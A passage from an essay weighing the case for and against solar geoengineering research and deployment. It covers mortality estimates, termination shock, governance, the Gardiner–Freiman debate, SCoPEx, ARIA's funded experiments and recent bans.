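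Reducing sunlight also doesn't undo everything that carbon dioxide does. The oceans absorb part of the gas and have become about 30% more acidic since the industrial revolution, which makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells. Particles would not stop this. They would cool the tropics more than the poles, where there is no sunlight in winter. They would also reduce evaporation, so a planet cooled back to its old temperature would have less rain than before. Sulphate droplets also help to destroy ozone, which would slow the recovery of the ozone layer.

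### The case that refusing research repeats the nuclear mistake

Supporters of research see a familiar pattern in which the danger of putting acid in the sky is vivid and new, while heat deaths are scattered and doctors seldom record heat as the cause. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says geoengineering was "pretty taboo for a long time" because people thought it would discourage cuts in emissions. If the technology would do more good than harm, refusing to study it is a false alarm, and the forgone benefit could be very large.

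Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024) made the best attempt to put a number on the benefit, in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*. They ran a detailed climate model three times: with the climate of the 1990s, with twice as much carbon dioxide, and with twice as much carbon dioxide and 1.7% less sunlight. Doubling carbon dioxide warmed the model's world by 2.5°C, and reducing sunlight removed 2.2°C of that. To estimate deaths in 24,378 regions in 2080, they then applied an earlier statistical study of how death rates in 40 countries vary with temperature, age, income and the climate people are used to. They assumed a population of 11.7 billion in that year.

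Each degree of cooling prevented about 4 deaths per 100,000 people a year, or more than 400,000 in all. Hot, poor places benefited most because that is where heat kills most people. The death rate fell by 4 per 100,000 in Delhi but rose by 14 in Boston, where, without the cooling, milder winters would have saved more people than hotter summers killed. About 65% of the world's people lived where the death rate fell and 35% where it rose.

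Harding and colleagues compared this with an earlier estimate of the direct harm from the particles. Under that estimate, cooling the planet by 1°C in 2040 would kill about 26,000 people a year, or 0.3 per 100,000, through air pollution and through skin cancer from a thinner ozone layer. On the central estimates, the benefit is 13 times the harm.

The ratio is highly uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the benefit is from 2.7 million deaths prevented each year to 1.2 million deaths caused, and the probability that the benefits exceed these direct risks is only 61%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the effect of temperature. Even if the particles were harmless, the probability would be 65%. A second climate model, which simulated real particles and spread the cooling more evenly between the tropics and the poles, gave a benefit close to zero in the 2050s but a larger one later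 in the century.

The study's estimate of the benefit is lower because it assumes that people will be much richer by 2080 and will have adapted to their climate. Without these two assumptions, each degree of cooling prevents 21 deaths per 100,000, five times as many. But the study leaves out the effects on harvests, floods, drought and war, and the danger of stopping geoengineering suddenly, and the researchers call it a first step. Anthony Harding concluded in Georgia Tech's announcement (2024) that the technology has risks but could relieve suffering, so people need to know how its risks and benefits compare.

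That is a good reason to do more research, but the 39% chance that the cooling would do net harm on these measures alone makes it a poor reason to start now. This resembles the worked example in which waiting is better than deploying, provided that research can show in time whether the cooling would do net harm.

Solar geoengineering research is slow, which strengthens the case for starting early. The *SAI Research Roadmap* from Reflective, an organisation that promotes such research, has three phases before any deliberate cooling: study of existing evidence, small outdoor experiments, and tests of how particles spread globally. Done one after another, they would take 10 to 22 years and cost $370 million to $1.4 billion. A government that banned all this work until it faced an emergency would then have to decide without the results.

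### The case for restraint

Opponents worry first about who would be harmed. Particles released in only one hemisphere push the tropical rain belt towards the other. Jim Haywood and colleagues found in 2013 that large volcanic eruptions in the Northern Hemisphere preceded three of the four driest summers between 1900 and 2010 in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. Balancing releases between the hemispheres should avoid this, and moderate cooling does less damage than fully reversing warming. Peter Irvine and colleagues calculated in 2019 that halving the warming from doubled carbon dioxide would make temperature, rainfall or storms significantly worse on less than 0.4% of ice-free land. But their simulation dimmed the sun evenly, which aircraft could not do exactly. Any country that suffered a drought during a real programme would blame it, and scientists might be unable to say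 whether the programme had caused the drought.

A second worry is that the prospect of cheap cooling will weaken the pressure to cut emissions. Experiments on individuals don't support this. Christine Merk and colleagues told some Germans about stratospheric particles, and those people then bought more carbon offsets than people who had not been told. Dan Kahan found that reading about geoengineering made Americans and Britons less divided over the evidence for climate change. But oil companies and finance ministries may respond differently, and they have more influence over emissions than survey participants do. Some economists have suggested the opposite effect, that countries might agree to deeper cuts because they fear a neighbour will otherwise start spraying, and nobody can tell which effect would be stronger.

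The danger most specific to this technology is *termination shock*. If particles were offsetting 1°C of warming and the flights stopped for good, most of that degree would return within a decade or two, several times as fast as the planet is warming now, leaving farmers and wildlife little time to adjust. The more warming a programme offsets, the worse the shock, so a society that used particles in place of cutting emissions would become more dependent on them every year.

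Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied in 2018 that such a shock is less likely than people assume. The particles would take months to fall out of the air, which leaves time to resume flights before much warming returns. Spare aircraft would be cheap compared with the damage from a shock, and many countries would have the means and a strong reason to take over if the first operator failed. A government that wanted to stop could phase the cooling out over decades. Parker and Irvine concluded that a programme with good backup could survive almost any attack, disaster or change of government.

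Their argument is convincing for ordinary interruptions. It is weakest for the case that worried Baum, a war or pandemic that stops the flights everywhere. The two sides are partly discussing different probabilities. A programme that masked only a few tenths of a degree of warming would avoid most of the problem.

People who live near a reactor can at least vote for the government that licenses it, but no elected body represents everyone who would be affected by a decision to use solar geoengineering. In 2010 governments agreed under the UN's biodiversity treaty to avoid large-scale geoengineering until they had better science and rules, but the decision has no legal force. Attempts to agree on more at the UN Environment Assembly failed in 2019 and 2024. One country acting alone may be less of a danger than the low price of solar geoengineering suggests. The Salata Institute's *Who could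 afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. A few powerful states acting together would be harder to stop.

In January 2022 Frank Biermann and more than 60 other scholars proposed an International Non-Use Agreement on solar geoengineering. Signatories would promise not to deploy the technology, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or support it in international institutions. Hundreds of academics have endorsed the proposal, and African environment ministers have called for a similar agreement. Supporters argue that fair worldwide control of the planet's temperature is impossible, so further development only makes unfair control more likely. The agreement would allow general climate research, but it would end most of the work that could show whether supporters'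 fears about rainfall are justified. A country that intended to use the technology could also refuse to sign.

### Gardiner and Freiman on the lesser evil

Stephen Gardiner, whose conditions for planning around the worst case came up earlier, is also the best-known philosophical critic of geoengineering. He disputes the seemingly sensible argument that people should prepare for geoengineering now because the world may one day have to choose between it and a climate catastrophe, and geoengineering would be the lesser evil.

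Gardiner replies that choosing a lesser evil can still be wrong, or can leave a permanent moral stain. He compares the choice to the one in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a Nazi officer forces a mother to decide which of her two children will die. Saving one child is better than losing both, but he argues that this misses most of what is terrible about her situation. He also stresses that the present generation, by failing to cut emissions, would create the emergency and leave its descendants a dreadful choice, then congratulate itself on having given them a tool. Geoengineering also moves risk from some people to others, who may have done nothing to cause the problem.

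In *Picking Our Poison*, Freiman (2022) argues only that people should choose geoengineering if they really are forced to choose between it and catastrophic environmental harm, and geoengineering would be less harmful. He is unpersuaded by the claim that geoengineering is unthinkable, because nobody can judge it without knowing the risk of forgoing it. The long-term effects of both geoengineering and unchecked warming are uncertain. People who tried and failed to win support for cutting emissions need not be guilty of anything if they study geoengineering as a backup. Freiman also discusses a view on which geoengineering is permissible in an emergency, but those who benefit must compensate those it harms.

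Freiman is more convincing about the emergency itself. If the programme would save millions of people, the regret of those who order it is a weak reason to let those millions die, but his conclusion depends entirely on that condition. Gardiner doubts that the world will ever have to choose only between the programme and those deaths, when it could also cut emissions faster, help people adapt or take in those who must move. He is right that a government can bring about the emergency by planning only for it. Both positions are compatible with funding research while cutting emissions, and neither supports deployment today.

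### Computers, balloons and deployment

The objections apply with very different force to research on computers, small outdoor tests and a programme that actually cools the planet.

| Objection | Models and laboratory work | Small outdoor tests | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to regional climates | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies fully |
| Weaker pressure to cut emissions | Possible | Possible | Most serious |
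| Termination shock | Does not apply | Does not apply | Grows with the warming hidden |
| No legitimate body to decide | Ordinary oversight is enough | National permits and local consultation could be enough | Applies fully |
| Momentum towards use | Slight | Moderate, especially if investors expect a profit | Strong, because stopping becomes dangerous |

The line between a test and deployment is less clear than the table suggests. A balloon experiment can show how droplets form and grow, and Reflective estimates that small experiments would remove about a quarter of the uncertainty over how much cooling a given amount of sulphur produces. But small experiments can't show how the monsoon would change. Global temperature varies naturally by about 0.1°C from year to year, so even if nothing else were changing, scientists would need to compare about 32 years before the cooling began with 32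 years after to detect a cooling of 0.05°C. Two years on each side would be enough to detect 0.2°C. A test large enough to give a quick answer about the climate is therefore already deployment, and the last of the learning has to happen with everyone exposed, which makes this an unusually clear case of Collingridge's dilemma.

The best-known small test of solar geoengineering, Harvard's SCoPEx project, never took place. Researchers wanted to send up a balloon to release no more than two kilograms of a powder such as chalk and then fly back through the plume to measure it. In 2021 they planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. An advisory committee recommended postponing the flight, and Harvard ended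 the project in March 2024.

Two kilograms of chalk is about a six-billionth of the amount needed to cool the planet by 1°C for a year, so it could not have harmed anyone. The Saami objected because of concerns about consent and where the research might lead, and those concerns deserved an answer before the team booked the flight. Still, the result was the loss of a measurement that posed no physical danger, which makes this the closest to a false alarm of any geoengineering decision so far.

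Britain has gone further: in May 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced £57 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate, including as many as five outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring it back so that researchers could see how it ages. Others would spray seawater to brighten clouds or pump water onto Arctic ice to thicken it. Applying the lesson of SCoPEx, ARIA requires an environmental assessment and consultation with local people before each outdoor test. The British government says it has no plans to use solar geoengineering.

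Private companies have fewer constraints. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" for them. After the company launched balloons in Mexico without permission, the Mexican government said in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. The EPA demanded information from the company in 2025. The amounts released are trivial and the launches have little scientific value. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is a more serious venture. It raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own particle, and it will earn that money back only if governments eventually buy the service. That gives it a reason to play down bad results, much as a mining union has a reason to emphasise the dangers of reactors. Publicly funded research with open data would be easier to trust.

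Engineered particles might be useful even if they are never used to cool the planet. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argues that they can help build the measuring tools that any decision would require, including a decision against the technology. Such tools would also help governments detect a secret programme.

In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of substances to affect the weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made it a crime, with fines of up to $100,000. Some supporters of these laws believe the conspiracy theory that the trails behind aircraft are secret chemical spraying. The laws make little distinction between releasing two kilograms of chalk and spraying from a fleet of aircraft, and a state ban cannot stop another country from changing the climate over that state.

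The European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a better restriction in December 2024. They recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering and asked the EU to seek an international agreement against deployment under present conditions. They would allow responsible research to continue and would review the evidence every five to ten years so that the restriction could be reconsidered. In *Planetary Power* (2026), the analyst Olivia Lazard found that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage, while its governance lags behind. If that continues, a cautious country that gives up research as well as deployment may have to judge someone else's programme with no experts of its own.
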